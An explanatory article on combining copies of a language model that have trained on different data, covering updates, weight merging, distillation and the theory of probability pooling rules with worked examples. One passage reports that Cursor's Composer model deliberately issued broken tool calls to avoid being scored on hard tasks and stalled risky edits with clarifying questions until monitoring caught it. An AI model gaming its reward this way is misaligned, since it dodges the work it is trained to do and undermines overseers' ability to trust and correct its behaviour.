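# Combining What Different Copies of a Model Have Learned Without Changing Its Objectives

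## What is combined, and what has to stay the same

A large language model consists of an architecture, which fixes the order of its calculations, and weights, the billions of numbers used in those calculations. Anyone who has the weights can make as many copies of the model as they like. If two copies then train on different data, their weights become different, and each copy can do things the other cannot. Their owner usually wants one model that can do all of these things, which requires combining what the copies have learned without changing the model's objectives.

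The simplest approach is to collect all the data in one place and train a single model on it. People combine copies when they cannot do that, or when it would take too long. In federated learning, hospitals or phones each train a copy on records that must not leave the building or the device, and send a central server only the resulting change in weights. When companies train one model across several data centres, the links between sites are much slower than the links inside a site, so each site trains its own copy for many steps before the sites exchange anything. Labs also combine copies late in development, when they have trained one on mathematics and another on coding, each by reinforcement learning (training that makes rewarded outputs more likely), and want both skills in one model.

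In each of these cases, the copies started from the same weights before being trained on different data. Much of what makes it possible to combine them depends on this shared start.

### How a copy learns

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how bad the model's outputs are on some data. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token (a word or part of a word). If that probability was 0.2, the loss is 1.61; if it was 0.6, the loss is 0.51. The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight went up slightly. A training step moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning continues this process on a model that already works, using a smaller and more specific set of data.

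Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes each large weight matrix and trains two thin matrices, called an adapter, whose product is added to the large one. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-32 adapter for it has about 262,000, or 1.6% as many.

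New training tends to overwrite old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An adapter leaves the original weights intact, but the adapted model can still get worse at other things. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning at Thomson Reuters improved performance on the target tasks while other capabilities deteriorated. This is also a problem when combining copies, because each copy may have forgotten something different.

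### Deployed copies that keep learning

A more ambitious use, still only a proposal, is to let each of the millions of copies of a model at work at any moment learn on the job and pass on what it learned. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for this in August 2026 in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. Patel imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone, each of whom practises once and leaves notes for the next. However long the notes were, the last student would not play well on the first try. Patel also distinguishes updating the weights that serve one user from pooling many users' versions back into the main model, and expects the pooling to be technically harder but solvable.

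In 2026 most deployed models did not learn in this sense. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how a company collects feedback, fine-tunes a new version, tests it and releases it. Conversations with users do not change the released weights. Most of what looks like learning is note-taking. Hornstein writes in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and Claude Code keeps notes on their preferences.

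*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) writes an agent's state as a pair, (θ, M), where θ is the weights and M is everything stored outside them, such as memories and skill files. Lessons in M are easy to share because combining them means copying and editing text. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with fixed weights built up stores of experience from feedback, and the stores stayed useful when a different model used them. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that good notes and long context windows (the text a model can take in at once) can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

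The experiments do not settle how much is lost by leaving θ unchanged. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 109 tasks in four environments. The model succeeded 28.8% of the time without adaptation, 49.4% when it kept earlier attempts in its context, and only slightly more, 51.6%, when reinforcement learning on the weights was added. *Sleep-Time Training* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) reported a result more favourable to changing the weights. Its method, which updates an agent overnight on corrected versions of the day's work, beat memory-based methods over four simulated days. The results may differ because a second model repairs the agent's mistakes before training in *Sleep-Time Training*, whereas the agent in the other study learns only from its own attempts and the feedback on them.

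At least one commercial product updates its weights from live use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the coding company Cursor turns its users' reactions into rewards, retrains its Composer model on them and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor pools the data and trains one line of weights, so it has no diverging copies to reconcile. A separate overnight update for each user, as in *Sleep-Time Training*, would produce diverging copies.

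### Four things that can be combined

**Output probabilities.** Each copy can answer the same question, and a pooling rule (a function that turns several probability distributions into one) then combines the answers. Suppose the question is whether a faulty driver caused a crash. The copies' shared starting point gives this a prior probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4 (the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false). Copy A reads a log entry that is six times as probable if the driver is faulty as it is otherwise. The probability of the evidence under a given hypothesis is called the likelihood, and multiplying the prior odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods gives 6 to 4, a posterior probability of 0.6. Replacing old probabilities with the old probabilities conditional on new evidence is called conditionalization. Copy B reads a different entry with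 a likelihood ratio of four and arrives at odds of 4 to 4, a probability of 0.5.

A single model that had read both entries would give odds of 24 to 4, or a probability of about 0.86, provided the entries are independent once the cause is known. To work that out from 0.6 and 0.5, someone would also need the prior and would have to know that the copies had read different entries. Output probabilities include each copy's conclusion but not the evidence behind it. Using them also takes a lot of compute, because every copy has to run for every answer.

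Probabilities are coherent when none is negative, when those of mutually exclusive outcomes add up (to one, if the outcomes cover every case), and when conditionalization links earlier beliefs to later ones. Someone who assigns 0.6 to a driver being faulty and 0.5 to its not being faulty would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that returns exactly 1. Careless pooling can produce incoherent probabilities from copies that are each coherent. If one copy assigns a claim 0.9 and another assigns it 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.3 for both the claim and its negation, which total 0.6 until rescaled. Pooling rules differ in which further requirements they meet, especially when new evidence arrives.

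**Gradients and local updates.** A copy can instead send the weight change computed from its own data. Updates are coherent, roughly, when the combined update is the one that a single model would have made on all the data. Take a model with a single weight, w. Copy A has 300 examples and the loss (w − 1)², and copy B has 100 examples and the loss (w − 5)². If every example counts equally, the whole system should minimise 0.75(w − 1)² + 0.25(w − 5)², which is lowest at w = 2. At w = 0 the two gradients are −2 and −10, and their weighted average is −4, the gradient of the combined loss. A plain average would give −6 and lead to w = 3, which minimises the loss when each copy counts equally, however many examples it has.

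Gradients don't preserve the individual examples, but if all copies compute them at the same weights, the combined gradient still gives the direction in which the examples together would move the weights. Copies can communicate less often if each takes many steps on its own and then shares only the total change, called a local update. Combining local updates doesn't guarantee the same result, because during those steps each copy moves towards the optimum for its own data (client drift).

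**Weights.** Someone who has only the finished copies can average their weights. The result takes no more compute to run than one copy, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives this as the main advantage over running them all. A copy's weights contain everything it has learned, most of which the other copies have learned too. Subtracting the starting weights they share isolates what is new. The weights don't record how firmly the data fixed each of them, so a plain average counts a weight that one copy's data determined precisely the same as one that another copy's data barely affected.

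Averaging also assumes that each position does the same job in every copy. A network's internal units can swap places without changing what it computes, so two networks trained from separate random starts will generally have them in different orders, and averaging the two is usually useless. Song and Zheng explain that fine-tuning from a shared start largely preserves the order.

In distillation, one model (the student) trains to reproduce the outputs of the copies (the teachers). The copies' weights can be far apart, because the student trains only on their outputs. The student may miss any behaviour that the training prompts don't bring out.

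The usual measure of the gap between student and teacher is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all outcomes, so the order of P and Q matters. Suppose the teacher gives two answers with probability 0.5 each, and the student gives them with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. Forward KL, which takes the teacher as P, is 1.61, and reverse KL, which takes the student as P, is 0.64. If the teacher and student swap probabilities, forward KL is 0.64 and reverse KL is 1.61. Forward KL therefore penalises a student mainly for neglecting answers the teacher gives, and reverse KL for giving answers the teacher almost never would. Minimising the ordinary language-model loss is equivalent to minimising forward KL with the data as the teacher. Reverse KL suits training on the student's own outputs, including multi-teacher on-policy distillation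 (MOPD), in which specialist copies score what the student writes.

### Two meanings of "objective"

Combining copies of a model can change either its training objective or its behavioural objective. The training objective is the weighted sum of losses that the whole system is meant to minimise. In the one-weight example, it was the formula containing 0.75 and 0.25. The behavioural objective is what the trained model acts to achieve, including what it refuses to do and what it treats as important.

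Cursor's Composer shows how the behavioural objective can change while the training objective stays the same. Composer calls tools when it edits code, for instance to read a file. Cursor's training process originally discarded every example with an invalid tool call, so those examples could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to issue broken calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. The reward rule had not changed, but the model had gone from trying to finish hard tasks to avoiding being scored on them. Jackson and colleagues describe a second case, in which Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and had to alter the training objective, by changing the reward function, to restore the intended behaviour.

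The two also need different checks. Whether the combined model still minimises the intended loss can largely be worked out from the weight each copy received and the number of steps it took alone. Only tests of the model's behaviour can show whether it still refuses what it should refuse, even if its loss is low.

### The decisions, in order

1. Decide whether to combine copies at all. If the data can go to one place, or if the lessons fit in notes, there may be no need.
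2. Write down what must stay the same: the intended weight of each copy's data, and the behaviour that the result has to keep.
3. Choose what to combine. Copies that are still training can send updates. Finished copies with a shared start can have their weights merged, and copies that have drifted too far apart for that can still teach a student or pool their answers.
4. For probabilities, find out which evidence the copies have in common before choosing a pooling rule, and whether they disagree about facts or about values.
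5. For updates and weights, set each copy's share and how long it may train alone. For a student, choose the prompts, the teacher for each prompt and the direction of the KL divergence.
6. Limit how much any single copy can change the result, in case it is faulty or someone has tampered with it.
7. Test the combined model against the copies and the shared start before it replaces them.

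## Choosing a rule for combining probabilities

When several copies of a model have answered the same question, their owner has to choose a rule for pooling their probabilities. The obvious rule is to take the average. An average of coherent probabilities is coherent, but a group that recalculates the average whenever its members learn something can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Other rules prevent this but have different faults, and several theorems show that no rule avoids all these faults.

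In most of the examples below, the copies have the same objectives and receive the same new evidence, and they differ only in the probabilities they assign.

### The linear pool and the geometric pool

Both rules start from a list of worlds, which are the most detailed possibilities we distinguish for the question. Exactly one world is true. A claim (an "event" in statistics) corresponds to the set of worlds in which it holds, and its probability is the sum of those worlds' probabilities. P₁, …, Pₙ are the copies' distributions over worlds, and w₁, …, wₙ are the copies' weights, which are nonnegative and sum to one.

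The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average. For every claim A,

F(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A).

The geometric pool is the weighted geometric average, rescaled. For every world ω,

F(ω) = c × P₁(ω)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(ω)^wₙ,

where c is the number that makes the pooled probabilities of all the worlds add up to one.

Suppose two equally weighted copies give a claim probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Linear pooling averages these to 0.7. If the only possibilities being pooled over are that the claim is true and that it is false, geometric pooling takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 9 and 1, so the pooled odds are 3 and the pooled probability is 0.75.

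The rules differ much more when one copy is nearly certain. If one copy assigns a claim a probability of 0.000001 and the other assigns it 0.5, the linear pool is 0.25 and the geometric pool is about 0.001. If any copy with positive weight assigns a probability of exactly zero, the geometric pool is zero, whatever the other copies assign. Language models rarely output an exact zero, but a very small number has nearly the same effect.

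The geometric pool also depends on how finely the possibilities are divided. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling*, Rodrigo gives heavy rain 1/6, light rain 1/3 and no rain 1/2, and Stefan swaps the first two numbers. Pooling over "rain" and "no rain" leaves no rain at 0.5. Pooling over all three possibilities raises it to about 0.515, because the two disagree about the kinds of rain and the geometric mean of two different numbers is lower than their average. Similarly, two copies of a language model may both give "yes" a probability of 0.5 but prefer different wordings of it, and a geometric pool over wordings would then lower the total for "yes". The owner should group equivalent wordings before pooling.

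Both pools are also compromises in a precise sense. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) shows that the linear pool minimises the weighted squared distance to the individual distributions and that the geometric pool minimises a form of KL divergence.

### The axioms

Researchers compare pooling rules using axioms, which are general requirements that a good rule might meet. In the table, Pᴱ is the distribution P conditioned on a claim E. Pᴸ is P updated on evidence with likelihood L(ω) in each world ω, which is done by multiplying each world's probability by L(ω) and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

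| Axiom | In symbols | What it means for copies |
|---|---|---|
| Eventwise independence | F(A) depends only on P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A) | The pooled probability of an answer depends only on the probabilities the copies gave that answer |
| Weak unanimity | If P₁ = … = Pₙ = P, then F = P | Pooling identical copies changes nothing |
| Unanimity per event | If Pᵢ(A) = x for every i, then F(A) = x | Agreement on one claim survives disagreement about others |
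| Anonymity | Reordering P₁, …, Pₙ leaves F the same | It makes no difference which copy gave which answer |
| Neutrality | Relabelling the worlds relabels F in the same way | The rule has no built-in preference for some answers |
| Commuting with conditionalization | F(P₁ᴱ, …, Pₙᴱ) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)ᴱ | An established fact can reach the copies before pooling or the pool afterwards, with the same result |
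| External Bayesianity | F(P₁ᴸ, …, Pₙᴸ) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)ᴸ | The same holds for evidence that only makes some worlds more probable |
| Preservation of independence | If Pᵢ(A and B) = Pᵢ(A)Pᵢ(B) for every i, then F(A and B) = F(A)F(B) | Pooling does not create a correlation that no copy believed in |

Conditionalizing on E is a likelihood update in which L is 1 in every world where E is true and 0 elsewhere, so external Bayesianity is the stronger of the two requirements about evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew use the name "external Bayesianity" for the weaker requirement, which matters when comparing their results with other people's.

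A dictatorship is a rule that always returns the distribution of one particular copy. It meets every axiom in the table except anonymity. It is sometimes the right choice, for instance when one copy has seen everything the others have and more. Otherwise it discards what the other copies learned.

### Why judging each claim separately leads to averaging

Eventwise independence lets the owner pool one claim at a time. It also prevents anyone from changing the result for one claim by adding others to the list, as Dietrich and List (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that when there are at least three worlds, the only rules that satisfy both eventwise independence and weak unanimity are linear pools.

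The proof uses two claims, X and Y, that cannot both be true but can both be false. If the copies give X the probabilities a = (a₁, …, aₙ) and Y the probabilities b = (b₁, …, bₙ), they give "X or Y" the probabilities a + b. By eventwise independence, the pooled probability of each claim depends only on the probabilities the copies give that claim, so we can write the pooled probabilities of X, Y and "X or Y" as G_X(a), G_Y(b) and G_XorY(a + b). Since pooled probabilities have to add up, G_XorY(a + b) = G_X(a) + G_Y(b).

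If every copy gives Y a probability of zero, the pooled probability of Y must also be zero, since the copies might all have the same distribution. Setting b to zero therefore shows that G_XorY and G_X are the same function, and setting a to zero shows that G_XorY and G_Y are too. This function, G, satisfies G(a + b) = G(a) + G(b) and stays between 0 and 1, so it must be a weighted sum w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ. The weights add up to one because a claim that every copy considers certain must get a pooled probability of 1.

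The theorem also rules out giving specialist copies more weight on the claims they know best. Suppose copy A gives three rival answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and copy B gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If A has a weight of 0.9 on the first answer, B has 0.9 on the second, and they count equally on the third, the pooled probabilities are 0.56, 0.56 and 0.2, which add up to 1.32 instead of 1. Weights can differ between separate questions only if nobody needs probabilities for claims that combine those questions.

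### How averaging loses money

Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, describe the board of a fictional company, Acme Corp, which is betting on the success of an anvil factory and a balloon factory. Half the board gives the anvil factory a probability of 2/3 and the balloon factory 1/3. The other half reverses these probabilities. Everyone thinks the two outcomes are independent and wants to maximise expected profit, and the board has agreed to bet according to its average probabilities.

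| | Both succeed | Only anvils | Only balloons | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anvil optimists | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| Balloon optimists | 2/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 |
| Linear pool | 4/18 | 5/18 | 5/18 | 4/18 |
| Geometric pool | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A stockbroker offers the board a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every member gives this a probability of 5/9, so the average is also 5/9. The bet's expected payout is $37,000 × 5/9, or about $20,556, which is more than it costs, so the board buys it.

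A year later the anvil factory fails. The first bet will now pay only if the balloon factory succeeds. The stockbroker offers a second bet, which costs 18 and pays 37 if the balloon factory fails. The members regard the two factories as independent, so they have not changed their estimates for the balloon factory. Half of them put its chance of failure at 2/3 and half at 1/3. The average is 1/2, which makes the bet worth 18.5, so the board buys it.

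The board has now paid 38. Exactly one of its bets will pay, so it gets back 37 whether the balloon factory succeeds or fails. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the first bet would have paid only if balloons failed, and the stockbroker would have charged 18 for a bet paying 37 if balloons succeeded. The average would again have been 1/2, and the board would have lost 1. Philosophers call this a diachronic Dutch book, which is a series of bets over time that together guarantee a loss, even though each is acceptable to the bettor when offered. Even if the stockbroker had announced the plan in advance, the board's policy would have required it to accept. No member betting alone would have faced a guaranteed loss, because each would have turned down one of the two possible second bets.

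The board's mistake was to average again after learning the anvil result. Before that result, the linear pool assigned 5/18 to "only balloons" and 4/18 to "neither", so its probability that balloons would succeed, given that anvils failed, was 5/9. If the board had conditionalized that pool instead, it would have valued the second bet at 37 × 4/9, or about 16.4, and refused to pay 18.

Elkin and Pettigrew prove the general result, which they credit to Madansky (1964). Let P and Q be two distributions with weights w and 1 − w, and let E be the evidence. The probability of X from pooling first, minus its probability from updating first, works out as

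w(1 − w) × (P(E) − Q(E)) × (P(X given E) − Q(X given E)) / (wP(E) + (1 − w)Q(E)).

For Acme this is 5/9 − 1/2 = 1/18. It is zero only if one party has all the weight, or the two agree on how probable the evidence was or on what it implies about X. Fixed weights can't guarantee either kind of agreement, so the only linear pools that always commute with conditionalization are dictatorships, which give one party all the weight. A server follows the equivalent of Acme's policy if it averages the copies' answers, sends every copy the same test result, and then averages their new answers.

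### How the geometric pool avoids the loss

Geometric pools are externally Bayesian, a result Dietrich and List attribute to Genest, among others. Updating multiplies each copy's probability for a world by the same likelihood, L(ω). The pool of the updated distributions is therefore proportional to

(P₁L)^w₁ × … × (PₙL)^wₙ = P₁^w₁ × … × Pₙ^wₙ × L^(w₁ + … + wₙ).

Because the weights add up to one, the last factor is L. The product is therefore the pool of the original distributions, updated once, so the order of pooling and updating makes no difference.

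For Acme, the geometric mean of 4/9 and 1/9 is 2/9. All four worlds therefore get 2/9, which rescales to 1/4. The pooled probability that exactly one factory succeeds is 1/2, so the first bet is worth 18.5 and the board declines to pay 20 for it. If the anvil factory then fails, the pooled probability that the balloon factory succeeds is 1/2, and the board buys the second bet for 18. This is an ordinary gamble that may gain 19 or lose 18.

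The board has escaped the Dutch book by rejecting a bet that every member wanted to take. Every member gave "exactly one succeeds" a probability of 5/9, but the pool gives it 1/2. The members agreed on 5/9 for opposite reasons, however, because the anvil optimists mostly expected only anvils to succeed and the balloon optimists mostly expected only balloons to.

The protection depends on pooling over all four worlds. Russell and colleagues note that a geometric pool over only "exactly one succeeds" and its negation would return 5/9, which would lead to accepting the first bet. The worlds therefore have to include every detail that later decisions will depend on.

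### Three impossibility results

Perhaps some cleverer rule could commute with conditionalization and still respect agreement. Russell and colleagues show that the options are few.

**Fact 1.** Only dictatorships satisfy eventwise independence and commute with conditionalization. Suppose every copy assigns a claim probability zero. Conditionalizing on the claim's negation then leaves every copy's probabilities unchanged, so it must also leave the pooled probabilities unchanged, which means the pool assigns the claim zero too. The proof of the averaging theorem needs unanimity only for probability zero, so the rule must be a linear pool, and the only linear pools that commute with conditionalization are dictatorships.

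**Fact 2.** No rule satisfies commuting with conditionalization, anonymity, neutrality and unanimity per event. Consider two copies and three worlds.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |
| Copy B | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |
| Pool that the axioms require | 5/14 | 5/14 | 2/7 |
| Copy A, once world 1 is ruled out | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Copy B, once world 1 is ruled out | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
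| Required pool, conditionalized | 0 | 5/9 | 4/9 |
| Pool of the updated copies that the axioms require | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both copies give world 3 a probability of 2/7, so by unanimity the pool must too. Swapping the copies and worlds 1 and 2 leaves the table unchanged, so by anonymity and neutrality those two worlds must get equal probabilities, 5/14 each. Once world 1 is ruled out, worlds 2 and 3 are symmetric in the same way and must get 1/2 each. But conditionalizing the original pool gives 5/9 to world 2 and 4/9 to world 3. A geometric pool avoids this contradiction by violating unanimity, since it gives every world 1/3 at the start even though both copies gave world 3 only 2/7.

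**Fact 3.** For two copies, the contradiction remains even without assuming neutrality. If a rule commutes with conditionalization, the ratio of two worlds' pooled probabilities can depend only on the ratio each copy assigns to them, because conditionalizing on the event that one of the two is actual leaves only those ratios.

In one case, two copies assign worlds 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities (1/6, 2/6, 3/6) and (1/6, 4/6, 1/6). In a second case, they assign (1/8, 4/8, 3/8) and (1/4, 2/4, 1/4). The ratios of world 3 to world 1 are 3 and 1 in both cases. The ratios of world 2 to world 1 are 2 and 4 in the first case and 4 and 2 in the second, but anonymity makes the order irrelevant. Both cases must therefore have the same pool. By unanimity, the pool gives world 1 a probability of 1/6, because both copies do in the first case, and world 2 a probability of 1/2, because both do in the second.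 The pooled ratio of world 2 to world 1 is therefore 3, the average of 2 and 4.

By the same argument, the pooled ratio must be the average of the copies' ratios for any two ratios of at least one and any pair of worlds. This leads to a contradiction when there are three worlds. If one copy assigns them probabilities (1/5, 1/5, 3/5) and another assigns (1/7, 3/7, 3/7), the average ratio of world 2 to world 1 is 2, and the average ratio of world 3 to world 2 is also 2. Multiplying these makes world 3 four times as probable as world 1, but both copies make it three times as probable, so the average is 3. The result extends to any even number of copies by splitting them into two equal blocs that each agree internally. Russell and colleagues do not settle the case of an odd number.

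They also prove that any rule that is neutral, commutes with conditionalization and is continuous (so that small changes in the copies' probabilities never make the pool jump) must multiply powers of the copies' probabilities and rescale. Under such a rule, the pooled ratio between two worlds' probabilities is some function of the copies' ratios. The ratio of world 3 to world 1 is the product of the ratios of 3 to 2 and 2 to 1, so the function must preserve multiplication, and only products of powers do this continuously. Anonymity makes the powers equal and weak unanimity makes them add up to one, which leaves only the equally weighted geometric pool.

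### The arguments for each rule

Elkin and Pettigrew offer several defences of linear pooling. One is that if the combined distribution is not a linear pool of the members' distributions, there is another distribution that every member expects to be more accurate. This holds for any standard measure of accuracy that rewards honest probabilities, such as squared error. A related argument about decisions, which they draw from Mongin (1995), is that any other rule that returns a single distribution will sometimes rank an option above one that every member expects to be better, even when everyone has the same values. Acme's refusal of the first bet is an example.

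A third argument is about estimates. If three people guess that a 91-kilogram marrow weighs 100, 94 and 93 kilograms, the squared error of their average guess is about 21.8, while the average of their squared errors is about 31.3. The squared error of the average guess is never larger than the average of the squared errors, whatever the true value.

These arguments are strongest when the pool summarizes what the copies think at one moment, and weaker when the aim is to learn from the copies. Elkin and Pettigrew acknowledge this with the case of an official who would adopt either of two experts' probabilities on hearing it alone. If the official isn't sure that the experts will agree, no coherent prior could make the right response to hearing both a weighted average that gives each expert some weight.

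The main argument for geometric pooling is that it gives the same result whether the copies update on shared information before or after pooling. Dietrich and List observe that if the order matters, anyone who controls when information comes out can influence the result. A copy that fetches test results for the others could do this. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2020) also defends the rule's treatment of zero probabilities, which critics usually count against it. Suppose one of three servers has failed, and each has a prior probability of 1/3 of being the one. Copy A has ruled out the first server and copy B has ruled out the second. The geometric pool gives the third server a probability of 1, which is what the combined evidence implies. The linear pool gives it only 1/2 and leaves 1/4 on each of the servers that a copy has ruled out.

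This argument holds only if the copies share a prior and their evidence is true and rules worlds out completely. A copy that wrongly rules out the server at fault would mislead the whole group. The argument also fails when evidence only shifts probabilities. In the earlier example of the faulty driver, either pool combines the copies' 0.6 and 0.5 into about 0.55, far below the 0.86 that the two log entries together support.

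A rule called upco can go beyond the highest individual probability. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, introduced it as part of a family of rules for learning from other people's opinions. For two probabilities p and q,

upco(p, q) = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)),

which amounts to multiplying the odds. One argument for it is a case in which a doctor is 97% sure of a dosage and an equally qualified colleague is 96% sure. Hearing this should arguably make the doctor more confident, but any average would make the doctor less so. Upco gives 99.9%.

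In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) defend upco for someone who hears opinions one after another. Suppose a reader combines their own probability for a claim with a columnist's, then adjusts everything else by Jeffrey conditionalization, which leaves all probabilities conditional on that claim, or on its negation, unchanged. The reader then does the same with another columnist's probability for another claim. Upco is the only rule that always gives the same final probabilities whichever columnist is read first, among rules that are symmetric and continuous, give a result that rises with the reader's own probability when the columnist's is 1/2, and return 1/2 when both probabilities are 1/2.

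In one example, a reader starts with probabilities of 0.4 for claim E and 0.5 for claim F. One columnist gives E 0.8, and another gives F 0.6. With upco, the reader ends at 0.72 for F in either order. With simple averaging, the reader ends at 0.59 for F after hearing about E first and 0.63 after hearing about F first. A copy that uses simple averaging has the same problem when reports from other copies arrive at unpredictable times, because its final probabilities depend on the order in which it receives them.

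Upco gives up weak unanimity, so two copies that both assign a probability of 0.8 get a pooled probability of 0.94. This makes sense if they reached 0.8 from separate evidence, but not if 0.8 just reflects what they learned before they were copied. Upco also counts shared graded evidence twice if the copies update on it before pooling. It is the simplest form of multiplicative pooling, and versions that correct for the prior can avoid counting it more than once.

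Russell and colleagues also consider a fixed-prior rule. The group chooses one prior and conditionalizes it either on the facts that every member is certain of or on the facts that any member is certain of. Both versions commute with conditionalization but ignore every opinion short of certainty. Acme's members were certain of nothing about the factories, so the board would bet according to the chosen prior alone. The rule also makes the pooled probabilities jump when a member's probability moves from almost zero to zero. For copies of a model, the obvious prior is the distribution of the model they all started from. The rule then amounts to sending established facts back to that original model and ignoring the copies' opinions, which works well if the copies can identify which facts are established.

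With equal weights and at least three worlds, the four rules compare as follows.

| Axiom | Linear | Geometric | Upco | Fixed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventwise independence | Yes | No | No | No |
| Weak unanimity | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Unanimity per event | Yes | No | No | No |
| Anonymity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neutrality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with a uniform prior |
| Commuting with conditionalization | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
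| External Bayesianity | No | Yes | No | No |
| Preservation of independence | No | No | No | No |

None of the four rules preserves independence in general, and it is debatable how much this matters. Elkin and Pettigrew think it matters a good deal. In their example, Bill and Sue both regard a coin toss and the weather as independent but disagree about the probabilities of each. A linear pool of their opinions makes the toss and the weather correlated, and a bookmaker exploits this to take a guaranteed $52.50 from them. But Bill and Sue lose only because they price some bets from the pool and others as if the coin and the weather were still independent. They would have been safe if they had priced every bet from the pool. Dietrich and List argue that only independence with a causal basis is worth preserving, not independence that just happens to hold in everyone's numbers. For copies, that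 might mean preserving the independence of two machines with no shared parts and not worrying about the rest.

Another approach is to report the whole set of the copies' distributions instead of a single one. This meets every axiom in Elkin and Pettigrew's comparison. But one badly mistaken copy can make the reported probabilities range from 0.01 to 0.99, and the set often doesn't determine which option to choose.

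The linear pool suits a one-off report of the copies' views because it is easy to explain and never contradicts a unanimous view. The geometric pool is the safer default for copies that share their evidence and will act together repeatedly, since the owner can pool their answers again after each new piece of evidence.

### Setting the weights

Equal weights are reasonable when the copies have had similar training and nobody knows which is better. Copies with a better record on comparable questions can have more weight. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, three epidemiologists give probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 that polio will be eradicated by 2030. The linear pool is 0.5 with equal weights, and 0.46 if the third epidemiologist, who does not work directly on polio, gets a weight of 1/5 and the others get 2/5 each. Near-duplicate copies also need care, because if two of three copies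 saw almost the same data, equal weights give that data about two thirds of the influence.

It is harder to say whether the weights should change when evidence comes in. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine two equally expert racegoers, Daniel and Fang. Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday, Fang thinks it very unlikely, and then they read that Sugar won. It seems natural to trust Daniel more from now on, and Elkin and Pettigrew use this to argue that external Bayesianity may not be desirable. They also cite a theorem from Raiffa (1968). If a linear pool of the updated probabilities is to match the original pool conditionalized on the evidence, each person's weight must change in proportion to the probability they gave that evidence.

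The right policy differs between the two pools. For example, copy A gives a claim a probability of 0.8 and copy B gives it 0.2, so with equal weights both pools are 0.5. A test then comes back positive, which has a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. Updating either pool on this result gives 0.8. Updating the copies first gives 0.94 for A and 0.5 for B. Before the test, A put the probability of a positive result at 0.68 and B put it at 0.32, so these are the new weights in Raiffa's formula.

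| Pool of the updated copies | Equal weights kept | Weights changed to 0.68 and 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Geometric | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The linear pool reaches 0.8 only if its weights are updated after the test, while the geometric pool reaches it only if its weights stay the same. Changing a geometric pool's weights after the test counts the same evidence twice, once through the copies' own updates and again through the extra weight given to the copy that predicted it. The pool is then no longer externally Bayesian, and the group is again exposed to bets like the ones Acme accepted.

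An owner who thinks one of the copies is probably right, but doesn't know which, can treat each copy's weight as the probability that it is right. This favors forming a linear pool once and then conditionalizing it on new evidence, which automatically updates the weights by Raiffa's formula. An owner who needs to pool again after each piece of evidence should use a geometric pool and keep the weights fixed.

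Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, worked out every externally Bayesian rule, and some of these rules let the weights depend on the opinions being combined. Dietrich and List explain the condition: if a shared piece of evidence could turn one set of opinions into another, both sets must have the same weights. In practice, the owner can set the weights from test results before a question opens and keep them until it closes. If a copy proves unreliable in the meantime, the owner should either wait until the next question to change its weight or recompute the earlier pool with the new weight as well.

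## Combining probabilities when each copy saw different data

The comparison of pooling rules above mostly assumed that the copies receive the same new evidence. Copies that have worked on different data need another rule, because each copy's probability reflects evidence that the others lack. This rule multiplies the copies' probabilities and divides out their shared prior so that the prior counts only once. It gives the right answer only if the copies' data are separate, which can't be determined from the probabilities alone.

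### Why agreement can call for a different answer

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that a software update is safe. Two copies of the model then run different tests on the update, and each ends up at 0.6. Both sets of tests counted against the claim, so together they should lower its probability further than either does alone. Any average of the two copies' probabilities, however, is still 0.6.

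The prior odds are 4, and a probability of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 1.5, so each copy's tests multiplied the odds by 1.5/4, or 0.375. Applying both sets of tests gives odds of 4 × 0.375 × 0.375 = 0.5625, which is a probability of 0.36.

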